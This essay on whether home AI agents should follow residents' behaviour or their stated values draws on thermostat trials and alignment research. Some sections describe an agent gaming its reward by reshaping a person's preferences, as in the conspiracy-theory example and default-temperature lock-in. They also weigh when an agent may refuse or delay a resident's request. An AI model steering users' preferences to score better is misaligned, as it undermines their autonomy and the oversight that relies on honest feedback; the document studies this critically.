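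The same thing can happen with smaller matters. Ruth may think that heating a room above 20 degrees is self-indulgent. But at 20 her hands are too stiff to play the piano, so she turns the heat up and scolds herself for weakness. The extra warmth lets her do something she cares about but never thought to list. Max may have ranked leisure first because everybody at work was talking about balance, and he may answer because he can tell that his boss is new, nervous and out of her depth.

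This is the most serious objection to letting stated values decide, but it doesn't show that behaviour is usually wiser. Huck deserves credit because of what moved him. If he had let Jim go out of laziness, he would have done the same thing without acting on any good reason. Max's log contains calls he took out of kindness and calls he took out of fear, without marking which are which. So Arpaly's argument gives an agent no general reason to follow behaviour, but it does show the danger of letting a stated value block what a person is trying to do.

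### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel compares six things an AI system could align with, mostly for the case of one person and one agent. The middle column of this table shows how each applies to Max.

| Target | What the agent would do when the boss calls | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Whatever Max told it, taken literally | A literal reading can miss the point |
| Expressed intentions | What Max meant by what he told it | Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful |
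| Revealed preferences | Let the phone ring, since he usually answers | People choose things that harm them, and adapt to bad conditions |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and knew the facts | The agent has to correct what it observes, and informed people can still want harmful things |
| Interests | What is objectively best for his well-being | What is good for one person may wrong another |
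| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Someone has to choose the values |

The first two targets differ whenever Max is imprecise. If he has told the agent to block work calls, a literal agent would block his boss even if she was calling to say his office was on fire, while an agent that followed his intention would put her through. Revealed preferences would be little help, because Max has never had such a call. Gabriel notes that behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices people actually face, so it is least informative about emergencies and other rare situations.

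Appealing to people's interests might resolve the conflict between what they do and what they say. Gabriel thinks disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow, since most people accept that it includes health, security, relationships and autonomy. This approach works better for a pensioner in a dangerously cold house than for Max. He has an interest in an undisturbed evening and another in keeping his job, and a list of what is good for people doesn't determine how much of one he should give up for the other.

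Gabriel favours the last target, but by "values" he means beliefs about what is good and what people ought to promote, including justice and rights. Max's ranking of leisure above work is much narrower and closer to evidence of his informed preferences, so Gabriel's conclusion doesn't support an agent that simply applies a resident's ranking. Gabriel finds moral principles attractive because they can combine a person's direction with fixed limits. One of his examples is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else.

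By that principle, Max's evening is his own affair. Ruth's heating is a harder case because her energy use may slightly affect many other people. If any contribution to pollution counted as harm, her agent could interfere with nearly everything she does. Counting only direct harm is more sensible for a domestic thermostat, though Mill's principle doesn't set the threshold. The decision then stays with Ruth, and her concern for the environment is a reason for her to weigh.

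### From preferences to good assistance

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that an agent's job is to match someone's preferences, except in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. Heating one room is probably such a task. A general assistant that also handles phone calls, locks and cameras has to work across situations in which people trade their values differently or refuse to trade them at all. If it optimised a single reward across all of these, it could apply a trade-off that Max made about groceries to decisions about his family.

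They also argue that a person's preferences can change without becoming more or less rational. Max may want every evening free at thirty and love his job at forty. If the agent served only his current preferences, it might have an incentive to change them. If it averaged over his past, present and future selves, somebody would have to decide how much each self counts.

Their alternative is to align a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the person wants, and avoids carrying preferences from one setting to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without favouring an option. It can put the person's values ahead of their immediate requests, but it also lets those values change. For Ruth, this would mean giving her accurate information about her heating and then leaving the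 dial alone.

The ideal is attractive, but it turns part of the disagreement into one about what counts as good assistance. A good human assistant might screen an employer's calls for one client but never consider it for another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't define the standard completely, and think society will have to decide on it together. Until it does, the standard will help more in easy cases than in Max's.

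In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 influential papers on aligning AI systems with human values and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. They also found that 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, while only 9 per cent based values on principles, and that 91 per cent didn't specify which group of people's values the system should follow.

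These figures describe one tradition more reliably than the whole field. The researchers drew their sample from papers that cited four well-known ones, at least three of which were about training systems with human preferences or feedback, so the sample was likely to contain many preference-based methods. The readers agreed 85.5 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, and 75.1 per cent on whether it defined values. Smart and colleagues also report that 53 per cent of the papers treated values as static, but this figure is unreliable because the readers agreed on that question only 51 per cent of the time.

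Smart and colleagues also criticise Schwartz's theory, from which SMASH takes its list of values. They consider the theory ultimately monistic, meaning that it reduces value to a single dimension, because it resolves conflicts through one hierarchy of importance. That is debatable, since someone can rank family above pleasure without measuring both on the same scale. They argue more convincingly that a value's meaning and rank depend on a person's circumstances. "Saving energy" may mean frugality to Ruth and climate policy to her neighbour, in which case a cheaper tariff would satisfy only Ruth.

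### Why a reminder needs less authority than a refusal

When Ruth turns the dial to 23, the agent has more options than following her action or her stated wish to save energy. It could heat the room, heat it and remind her of that wish, delay the change for ten minutes, or refuse and stay at 20.

According to Infante and colleagues, Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish rational persuasion from deceiving people, limiting their options or exploiting flaws in their thinking. Persuasion leaves people in control of their own decisions, whereas the other methods may circumvent their will. Infante and colleagues suspect that this distinction, too, assumes an inner rational agent, but the practical difference between a reminder and a refusal doesn't depend on one. Ruth can still do everything she could do before after a reminder, but she can't have a warm room after a refusal.

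A reminder also needs far less evidence than a refusal. The agent only has to know that Ruth stated the value and may not have it in mind. If it is wrong, she loses a few seconds. To refuse, the agent would have to be confident that she still holds the value, that it covers tonight, that it outweighs her comfort and that she has no good reason she hasn't mentioned. Arpaly's case shows how easily the last assumption can fail. An agent that enforced what Huck took to be his duty would have handed Jim over, whereas Huck could have ignored a reminder.

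A reminder can still turn into pressure. Telling Ruth once what the extra three degrees cost last month helps her decide, but showing her an upsetting picture of a polar bear every evening is an attempt to wear her down. If she says she wants the room warm, the agent should record her answer and not raise the subject again until something relevant changes, such as the price of gas.

A delay can be closer to a reminder or to a refusal. Waiting ten minutes for the heating barely inconveniences Ruth, because the room takes longer than that to warm up anyway. But the delay still relies on inconvenience and gives her no new reason to reconsider, so it needs more justification than a reminder, preferably her agreement in advance. For a phone call, even a short delay can amount to a refusal.

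Refusing is easier to justify if Max asks for it himself. He could tell the agent on Sunday to block work calls until Friday, even if he later begs it not to. If he changes his mind on Tuesday, the agent has to choose between two things he has said. His Sunday instruction deserves some weight because he gave it specifically to restrain himself, whereas he doesn't give the same permission by ranking leisure above work in general. Even with his consent, the block should expire on a set date and let a second call through if it comes within a few minutes, because Max couldn't foresee everything on Sunday.

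Often Max won't have asked for anything when the phone rings, so the agent has no request to follow or refuse. It can still choose the action that leaves him more options. For example, it can ring the phone quietly and show a note on the television that he had wanted the evening free, so that he can decide whether to answer. If it silently sends the call to voicemail, it decides for him, and he may not learn of the call until the programme ends.

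### The claims of other people in the home

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant might try to dissuade someone who wishes harm on another person out of anger, and might refuse a request to harm others directly. A resident's authority over their own life doesn't extend to the people they live with. If Max's phone wakes the baby, his partner's interests matter too, and neither his call log nor his ranking reflects them.

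But the agent shouldn't treat everything Max's partner wants as such a claim. Gabriel warns that people have preferences about how others behave, and that automatically counting these preferences can restrict other people's freedom. A partner who can't sleep has a stronger case than one who disapproves of working in the evening. The agent could address the first complaint by making Max's watch vibrate instead of ringing the phone. It has no similar reason to act on the second, which the couple can discuss themselves.

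Shared heating is more difficult because a room has only one temperature. A common proposal is to score each option for each person and add up the scores:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is how good option x is for person i, and wᵢ is the weight of that person's score. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a decision-maker has to use a formula of this kind if it and everyone concerned obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and if it prefers an option whenever everyone else does. He separately argued for equal weights. Suppose Ruth's father moves in with her and her partner, and they score two settings out of ten:

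| Setting | Ruth | Partner | Father | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 degrees | 6 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 2 |
| 22 degrees | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 4 |

With equal weights, the agent chooses 19 degrees and leaves the father cold. If it gave priority to whoever is worst off, it would choose 22 degrees. The totals also depend on whether all three people use the scale in the same way. If the father is reluctant to complain and his real scores are twice those he reports, the totals become 19 points for the cooler setting and 22 for the warmer one, so the agent would choose 22 degrees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that any comparison between people's scores needs a further moral justification, which the formula doesn't provide.

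They describe other ways to make shared decisions, such as giving most weight to the people an action affects most or giving some people a veto. In their example, copyright holders could block an AI system from copying their work even if most users would enjoy the result. Similarly, three residents who like the recordings from a living-room camera shouldn't be able to outvote a fourth who doesn't want to appear in them. But a veto over the heating would let one person hold the whole household at the temperature they prefer, so vetoes suit decisions about privacy better than decisions about comfort.

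An agent can't weigh claims that it has no record of. The person who installs the system usually states the values, and other residents may appear in its data only as unexplained changes to the thermostat. Ruth's father might turn the heating up every afternoon, and an agent that knew only Ruth's values would remind her to save energy. It should ask who changed the setting before it reminds anyone. A guest has stated no values and left no history, but can still reasonably object to being recorded in the spare room.

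## Which approach leaves residents better off

Even if Ruth's agent is entitled to follow her thermostat setting, doing so may not leave her better off. At 23 degrees she is comfortable and probably pleased with the agent that evening, but she uses more energy than at 20 and may be less pleased when she sees the bill. Comfort, energy use, satisfaction at the time and satisfaction on reflection are separate outcomes, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another. Field trials have mostly measured energy use.

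### Overrides and energy savings

The most rigorous evidence comes from two randomised trials in California, which Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) report in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*. The researchers offered a free Honeywell smart thermostat to a random half of 1,385 volunteer households and tracked electricity and gas use in all of them over 18 months in 2012 and 2013. Installers fitted the thermostat in 73 per cent of the homes offered one, and the researchers accounted for the rest in their analysis. Residents programmed the schedule themselves and could change the temperature by phone. When they chose a setting, the thermostat showed them how it compared with similar households' settings.

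On average, the thermostat reduced electricity use by 0.09 per cent and increased gas use by 1.70 per cent, and neither change was statistically significant. Engineering models of the kind energy companies use to justify subsidies had predicted savings of 1.3 per cent on electricity and 4.0 per cent on gas. The margin of error for gas runs from a saving of about 2 per cent to an increase of about 6, so it excludes the predicted saving. For electricity the margin is nearly 4 per cent in either direction, so a saving of 1.3 per cent remains possible, although Brandon and colleagues claim their most detailed estimates rule it out.

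The schedules were fairly economical. Typical settings in the logs of 372 households were in line with the US Department of Energy's recommendations of 68°F (20°C) for heating and 78°F (26°C) for cooling. But residents overrode them 1.7 times a day on average, usually to make the home warmer in winter or cooler in summer. Brandon and colleagues conclude that these overrides cancelled out the savings.

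Other comparisons support this only in part. Households that scheduled more temperature changes than the median used about 8 per cent less gas than the control group, and the 10 per cent that scheduled the most used 19 per cent less. The 10 per cent that overrode the schedule most often used about 32 per cent more. The researchers caution that the way people used the thermostat may not have caused these differences. A family at home all day with a baby may override the schedule often, but would also heat more with any other thermostat. And households that rarely overrode their schedules didn't use significantly less gas than the control group, which is surprising if overrides are the main reason the savings disappeared.

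A schedule is closer to an intention than to a value, but residents set it in advance, when they can think about the bill, and override it when they feel cold. So the logs record something like Ruth's divergence in several hundred real homes. An agent that learned from the overrides would have used more energy, and one that refused them would have saved energy by leaving people uncomfortable. The trials didn't measure comfort, so we can't tell from them which would have been better for residents. A family whose bill stayed the same but whose living room was warmer at breakfast may well have benefited from the thermostat.

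Residents may be more willing to give up comfort for a short time and a specific reason. On the 18 days when the local utility asked customers to save electricity, homes with the smart thermostat used 4 per cent less than the control group. But hourly alerts from the state grid operator had no significant effect. The researchers also tested many subgroups, so the 4 per cent difference could be due to chance.

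*A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* reports better results from a pilot of the Nest thermostat in Pasco, Washington, between 2013 and 2015. Average indoor temperatures and heat-pump running times fell, and the average home made significant savings, but savings varied widely. Some residents chose higher temperatures after getting the thermostat and others chose lower ones. The pilot differed from the Californian trials in its climate, heating equipment and thermostat, any of which could explain the better result. The pilot doesn't show that learning from behaviour saved the energy, because the Nest also changed how the heat pumps switched on and off.

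### Living with a thermostat that learns

For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had installed a Nest. Ten of these households also kept diaries for three weeks.

The thermostat often treated a one-time change as a routine. One man turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked the heat, and the Nest then added the change to his daily schedule. He had been happy with the thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it. Q-SMASH's reward rule could make a similar mistake with Max's urgent calls.

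Nine participants found that the Nest remembered their settings well enough, while eight thought the learning didn't work well. Many of the nine kept regular hours or a constant temperature, so learning from behaviour worked best for people for whom an ordinary timer would nearly have been enough.

Residents found ways around the errors. Some deleted odd entries or rewrote the schedule by hand. One man erased the whole schedule after a week, then adjusted the temperature no more than three times a day so that the thermostat would have less to memorise. Another programmed the thermostat himself because he didn't want it to learn from his family, who he thought chose extreme temperatures and forgot to change them before going out. For him, more data about the household would have made the schedule worse.

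Most participants were nevertheless satisfied, largely because the Nest looked good and was easy to control by phone. Many couldn't tell whether it saved energy. In four of the ten diary households, it sometimes didn't detect that everyone had left, so it kept running the heating or cooling. Several people said they preferred comfort to saving energy. The sample was unusual, since 18 of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostats were men, and participants tended to be affluent and keen on new technology.

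Yang and Newman suggest letting residents flag a change that the thermostat shouldn't learn from. This would have helped the man with the visiting daughter, but the researchers note that people don't always know at the time whether a change is an exception.

A follow-up study, *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014), found a different problem. The researchers interviewed 15 people from nine of the households, 12 to 21 months after they had installed the Nest. Most now used it only to change the temperature directly, and many hadn't checked their schedule or energy history for at least six months. When asked to look, five were surprised by what they found. One man's air conditioning had been cooling his empty home to 80°F (27°C) at weekends, although he let it reach 85°F (29°C) when he was out on weekdays. He had never changed the default. A couple who thought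 the Nest understood their needs discovered that one of their two thermostats had no schedule.

These residents were content until they saw the record, so a rating collected a day earlier would have differed from one collected afterwards. A falling number of overrides, as in the iDorm, is therefore a weak sign of satisfaction, since residents may have stopped checking the agent. But second thoughts don't always lead to action. One woman said she might start checking the thermostat before leaving home, then admitted she wouldn't.

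Habitual settings can also be a poor measure of comfort. The same paper describes a woman who usually turned up her conventional thermostat from 64 to 70°F (18 to 21°C) when she came home in winter. She once forgot, and noticed only after her husband had remarked on the cold two days in a row. She concluded that people can tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they realise, though the cold evidently bothered her husband more. Ruth might find that she is comfortable at 21°C, but the agent would need to ask everyone in the room.

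### Letting residents choose the trade-off

ThermoCoach, an experimental system described by Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues (2016) in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, learns from behaviour when a home is usually empty but asks the resident how much comfort to give up. It tracks occupancy with motion sensors and Bluetooth tags, then emails the resident the current schedule and three alternatives. The alternatives keep the household's usual temperatures while people are at home and save energy for progressively longer periods when they tend to be out. Each comes with a predicted saving of 5, 7 or 10 per cent and a prediction about comfort, from "Barely change" to "Will decrease". Residents can activate a schedule with one click or edit it first. In effect, they choose λ, the weight on discomfort, instead of leaving it to a designer.

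In a 12-week trial in 2014, the researchers gave every home a Nest thermostat and divided the homes into three groups. One group programmed the thermostat by hand, another used its automatic learning, and the third programmed it by hand with ThermoCoach's recommendations. The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7 per cent more energy than the group that programmed by hand without recommendations and 12.4 per cent more than the automatic learning group. Pisharoty's (2014) thesis on the system, *ThermoCoach*, reports similar results for costs in 39 homes. Compared with programmable thermostats, ThermoCoach reduced costs by 5 per cent, while the Nest's learned schedules increased them by 7 per cent.

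Eight of the 13 homes in the ThermoCoach group adopted a recommended schedule. Six of those eight had previously kept the same temperature whether or not anyone was at home. In interviews, residents said they liked having concrete options that matched when they came and went. Most of them probably had no objection to saving energy while the house was empty, but hadn't worked out how to do it.

The comparison between ThermoCoach and the Nest is the closest these field studies come to comparing the approaches, and it favours combining behaviour with an explicit choice. However, each group had only about 13 homes, so a few unusual households could have had a large effect. Participants were also highly educated, with a master's degree or doctorate in 25 of the 36 homes interviewed. The comparison was uneven because ThermoCoach only recommended ways to save energy, while the Nest learned from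 changes that people often made for comfort. A resident who cared little about saving energy might have been happier with the Nest.

### What people want and what they would like to want

An experiment with news articles comes closer to testing satisfaction on reflection. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 articles shared on social media, and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers used these ratings to train two models, one to predict actual preferences and the other to predict ideal preferences, from how a person responded to other articles.

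In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 articles and then received one recommendation, based on their predicted actual preferences, their predicted ideal preferences or chance. They could choose to read it or a random article, but everyone ended up reading the recommended one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models made different recommendations. The figures are average ratings on a seven-point scale, except in the first row.

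| Measure | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the company had their best interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Participants in the ideal group were also willing to pay about 19 per cent more for the service. They enjoyed their articles less but were more likely to feel that reading them had been worthwhile. Khambatta and colleagues found ten of the 11 differences they had predicted. The exception was that the actual group wasn't more inclined to read similar articles in future.

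This is good evidence that satisfying an immediate want and leaving people feeling better off can require different choices. It's weaker evidence for following stated values, because both models learned from statements. People's answers to "How much do you actually want to read this?" describe a desire and may differ from what they click on. Both models also made their predictions from the same record of responses. The experiment therefore compares two learning targets rather than behaviour with statements. It suggests that an agent can partly predict a person's ideals from behaviour if other people have told it theirs.

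The benefits were also self-reported, right after participants read a single article, with no follow-up a month later. In the main comparison, the ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a celebrity paternity scandal. People may say that finance tips made them better off because that seems like the right answer, whether or not they ever use the advice.

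Television is probably the most similar to these recommendations. A resident may want another episode now but ideally want to go to bed, and can easily ignore a poor suggestion. Lighting creates fewer such conflicts because few people have ideals about it beyond not wasting electricity. Following an ideal about heating would mean several hours in a cooler room, perhaps for other people too, rather than reading a slightly dull article. Phone calls are the least similar, because Max can't take his boss's call later in the way he could read an article later. He might feel that his evening was well spent and still have trouble at work in the morning.

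An agent that relied only on residents' statements would also make errors. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues that people often know which of two things they prefer without knowing how they came to prefer it. Ruth, for example, may be right that she likes the room at 23 but wrong about why. The article recommends that algorithms use self-reports alongside behaviour and other signals, such as how quickly people respond. That fits ThermoCoach's results, but the best mixture for a home is not yet known.

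### A trial that would compare them directly

None of these field studies compares an agent that follows behaviour with one that follows stated values in real homes. Their thermostats also date from 2015 or earlier, so they couldn't ask residents in ordinary words why they turned up the heating, as a language-model assistant could in 2026.

Heating would suit a direct comparison, because both agents can control the same device and residents can easily correct a mistake. For the first four weeks of winter, every home would run on a schedule its residents had set, and the researchers would record the overrides. All the adults would also answer specific questions about their values, such as whether they would accept a room one degree cooler for a given saving.

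The researchers could then calculate what each agent would do in each home and select the homes where the two would often differ by at least a degree. They would have to do this before assigning any agents. If they sorted homes afterwards by how residents had used the agents, they would face the same difficulty Brandon and colleagues had with households that often overrode their schedules.

They would then randomly give half of the selected homes an agent that learned from overrides and the other half an agent that acted on the stated values. Both agents would come with the same app and the same description, since people might rate an agent more highly just because they were told it respected their values. Residents in both groups could override any setting, and neither agent could let the home become dangerously cold. A third group could try an agent that pointed out mismatches between residents'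 overrides and their stated values and asked what to do.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Quick ratings from every resident on random evenings | People who are comfortable may not bother to answer |
| Energy use | Meter readings, adjusted for the weather | A home that is too cold also scores well |
| Satisfaction at the time | A rating of the agent the same evening | Residents may not have noticed what it did |
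| Satisfaction on reflection | A monthly rating, after residents see what the agent did and what it cost | People may give the answer that sounds responsible |

The necessary number of homes depends on the outcome. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, a standard approximation is:

homes per group = 16 × (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much homes vary, and δ is the difference to be detected. The margins of error in the Californian trials imply a σ of roughly 27 per cent of average gas use, after adjusting for each home's earlier use. Detecting a difference of 4 per cent would therefore take about 730 homes per group. If the ThermoCoach homes varied as much, groups of 13 could reliably detect only differences of about 30 per cent or more.

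A study of satisfaction on reflection would need far fewer homes. In the news experiment, ratings of feeling better off differed by about 0.7 points between groups, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. Detecting a difference that large would take about 120 homes per group, although the difference in a heating study might well be smaller.

After two months the homes could swap agents, so that each resident would live with both and could then choose one to keep. The researchers should still base their main result on the first two months, because habits formed with one agent could affect how residents used the next. If the value-following agent received lower ratings on cold evenings but higher ones at the end of the month, heating would show the same pattern as the news articles. If its ratings were lower at both times, that would be a strong reason to let Ruth's agent follow the dial.

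A trial with phone calls would need a different design, because randomly diverting calls from Max's boss could get Max fired. The researchers could let every call ring and record what each agent would have done. At the end of the week, they could show Max the calls where the agents disagreed and ask which decision he would have preferred. This would measure only his judgement in hindsight, not how he would have felt during an evening when the phone stayed silent.

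## When the agent changes the behaviour it learns from

A home agent also influences the behaviour it observes. It controls the temperature residents come home to, the lighting in the rooms they enter and which calls they hear. Residents form habits around those settings, and the agent then learns from these habits.

In the simplest version of this loop, the agent sets a default, and the resident accepts it because changing it takes effort. The agent counts the acceptance as a preference, so it keeps the default, and the resident accepts it again. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar process in people's choice of media. A repeated choice may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure or both, and the process doesn't always escalate.

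### How a small bias becomes a habit

Suppose Max would set his living room to 20 degrees if he chose for himself, but his new thermostat starts at 21. He won't get up for a difference of one degree. The agent averages his choices, and counts every evening without an override as a choice of the current temperature. After 30 evenings he feels warm and turns it down to 20. The average is then:

(30 × 21 + 1 × 20) / 31 ≈ 20.97

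The agent keeps heating to 21 and now has a month of data supporting that setting, though it is as wrong as it was on the first day. Max would have to turn the temperature down on 30 evenings to bring the average to 20.5.

Max's preference may also change. If he gets used to 21 degrees, 20 will start to feel cool, and he will choose 21 even after a reset. The agent's error will then have become his preference, so watching him for longer won't reveal the error.

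An agent that keeps trying settings that use less energy, as the Neural Network House did, can shift Max's preference further. Suppose he tolerates one degree below his preferred temperature, and each month his preference moves halfway towards the temperature he is living with. The agent lowers the room to 19 degrees, and his preference falls from 20 to 19.5. The agent can then lower the room to 18.5 without him overriding it. After four months the room is at 17.5 and Max would choose 18. He has never touched the thermostat, so the agent has a perfect score on the usual measure, the number of overrides.

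Real people only partly follow defaults. In *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) randomly changed the default settings of office thermostats and observed the settings employees chose over six weeks in winter. Lowering the default by 1°C lowered the chosen setting by 0.38°C on average. They attributed 65 per cent of this effect, about 0.25°C, to the occupants' behaviour.

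If everyone followed the default to that extent, and an agent used each chosen setting as the next default, a bias of one degree would shrink to 0.38, then 0.14, then 0.05, so partial acceptance alone wouldn't preserve it. But according to the working-paper version, employees who had adjusted their thermostats more before the experiment were less influenced by the default. An agent would soon learn these employees' preferences, but could stay wrong indefinitely about a colleague who never adjusts the thermostat.

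Leaving a setting alone may not mean that the resident tolerates it. In *Nudgeable, to a degree*, an experiment with temperature defaults in university halls, some residents kept the default because they didn't believe they could change it. Overrides may also become rarer with time. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a theoretical framework, proposes that long-term users of language models become less motivated to correct them, until correction begins to seem optional. This fits the Nest owners who hadn't checked their schedules for six months.

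### A simulated home that unsettled one resident

An agent can also disrupt behaviour unrelated to the settings it controls. In *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior*, Suman, Etemad and Rivest (2021) simulated a Q-learning home that controls temperature and humidity. The home receives a reward of −1 each time the resident changes either by hand. It also has access to the resident's current activity, which is rest, leisure or a physical workout.

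The simulated residents also learn. They choose an activity, then decide at each step whether to continue, leave, or adjust the temperature or humidity. They gain reward for pursuing an activity and lose it for discomfort, measured on a standard scale from −3 (coldest) to 3 (warmest). Each resident trained alone for 350 episodes and then with the home for another 150. The researchers repeated the experiments 50 times with different starting conditions.

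The researchers trained the home on Resident A, the average person. B prefers different temperatures. C and D accept a much narrower range of conditions and get an extra reward, representing relief, for leaving an uncomfortable room. D has the same metabolism as A, but C's is different, so C prefers different temperatures.

| Resident | Steps to set temperature and humidity, without the home | With the home | Average reward, without the home | With the home |
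|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 11 | 253 | 260 |
| B | 13 | 9 | 255 | 256 |
| C | 31 | 42 | 264 | 197 |
| D | 32 | 29 | 245 | 251 |

The home saved A, B and D some effort, although B's reward hardly changed. C's reward fell by a quarter, and its standard deviation rose from 3.3 to 18.2. C had finished every activity when alone, but sometimes left some unfinished once the home was running.

C's Q-values help explain why. With the home, the average value C expected from completing the current activity rose from 1.1 to 1.34, while the value expected from other activities rose from 0.012 to 0.098. C switches activities when the second value is higher than the first, which happened in more situations than before. This switching made it hard for the home to learn what C wanted during any one activity, so C had to make more corrections.

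Suman and colleagues emphasise C's different reward structure, but D has the same structure as C and behaved normally, so C's metabolism also mattered, perhaps because the home had trained on someone who preferred other temperatures. The result also doesn't show that the home gained by manipulating C. The home's reward falls with every manual change, and C spent more steps making them, so the home probably did worse too.

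Part of the effect may come from how the researchers modelled relief. At a discomfort score of 2, C loses two points by staying and gains two by leaving, before a separate penalty for abandoning the activity. In the simulation, C can therefore end up better off than if the room had been comfortable all along, whereas a real person who walks out of a cold room is relieved but no better off than that.

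The experiment shows that, under these rules, a home with a reward that looks harmless can disrupt a resident's activities, and that it can help three residents while harming a fourth. It can't show how often this happens to real people, or whether anyone would abandon a workout because the agent changed the temperature. Suman and colleagues based their simulated residents on an earlier model that had matched how real people switch between tasks, but their own study had no human participants. A field trial could test this by comparing how often residents interrupt their activities before and after an agent takes over the heating.

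In *Lessons From An Adaptive House*, Mozer, Dodier and colleagues list "mutual adaptation" among the lessons of the Neural Network House project, but they don't describe any habit that the residents changed. Their lighting controller counted a discomfort cost of one cent for each device that someone adjusted by hand. That cost would fall just as much if the residents got used to what the house did as if the house learned what they liked. Mozer and colleagues also recommend giving residents information, such as the consequences of turning up the thermostat, so that they at least adapt knowingly.

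### Scoring an agent by preferences it can change

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the reward for an action in a given situation stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. They add a variable θ (theta) for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward depends on θ, and the agent's actions can change it:

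P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a, taken in situation s with a person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and state θ′.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, so the first has a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. After three steps the total is +100, which is more than the system would get by leaving him alone. An agent that maximises total reward, scoring each step by Bob's preferences at the time, will therefore change him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

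Planning less far ahead only partly solves the problem. If the discount factor γ in Q-learning is 0, the agent won't give up reward today to make a resident easier to please next month, but it also can't learn that something the resident likes tonight will annoy them next week. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks at first but later makes users lose trust in the system.

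They compare eight ways to score an agent. Suppose Ruth thinks in October that 20 degrees is warm enough, and the agent could get her used to 23 by February. Each method relies on a different version of Ruth:

| Method | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ruth on each day | The agent may gain by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Ruth in February | Any influence is acceptable if she approves afterwards |
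| Initial reward | Ruth in October | The agent may hold her to a view she has given up |
| Natural shifts | Ruth as she would have become without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ruth on each day, but the agent may not alter how her preferences develop | The agent may have to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Ruth now, ignoring later effects | The agent is less capable and can still influence her |
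| Privileged reward | The version of Ruth the designer considers right | Someone has to choose that version |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version she could become | Often only inaction satisfies all of them |

Learning from overrides is closest to real-time reward, and acting on values that Ruth stated during set-up is closest to initial reward. Q-SMASH starts near initial reward and moves towards real-time reward as it consults the user more, so it could have the problems of both.

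Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows all the person's possible preferences and how they change, which no home agent does. They use deliberately simple examples to prove that each method can fail, but they don't estimate how often it would fail in a home. Better sensors wouldn't remove these failures, because they occur even when the agent has perfect knowledge.

### Whether stated values stay fixed

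Ruth's October statement stays the same even if the agent's heating gradually changes her habits. This gives stated values an advantage over a log of overrides. If she said that 20°C was warm enough and now lives at 23°C without complaint, the written record at least shows that something changed.

The record doesn't show whether the change was bad. Ruth may have developed arthritis, in which case holding her to the answer she gave in October would be the lock-in Carroll and colleagues warn about. They also show that acting on someone's initial wishes can change the person. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so his assistant encourages him to become one. He then hates it, and an assistant that still served his original ambition would keep him writing poetry.

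Ruth's values, like her habits, can change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and review evidence that all four change. They also report that choosing something can make a person value it more, most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain. People who have never thought much about room temperature are therefore the most likely to adopt the agent's default as their own preference, and their earlier statements are probably the least reliable evidence that the default is wrong for them.

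Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how a person and an assistant influence each other. At each step, the assistant's picture of the person's values moves a fraction u of the way towards the actual values. The person's values move a fraction k of the way towards the assistant's picture, because the person relies on the assistant and finds it convincing. The person also learns from changing circumstances. If circumstances change at a steady rate, and other people's influence and random changes are left out, the equations give:

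lag with the assistant = lag without it × (1 + k / u)

The lag is how far the person's values trail behind those that would suit their circumstances. With k at 0.1, the assistant triples the lag when u is 0.05 but increases it by only half when u is 0.2. An assistant that acts on old statements and rarely updates them can therefore slow a person's adjustment to a new job or a new baby.

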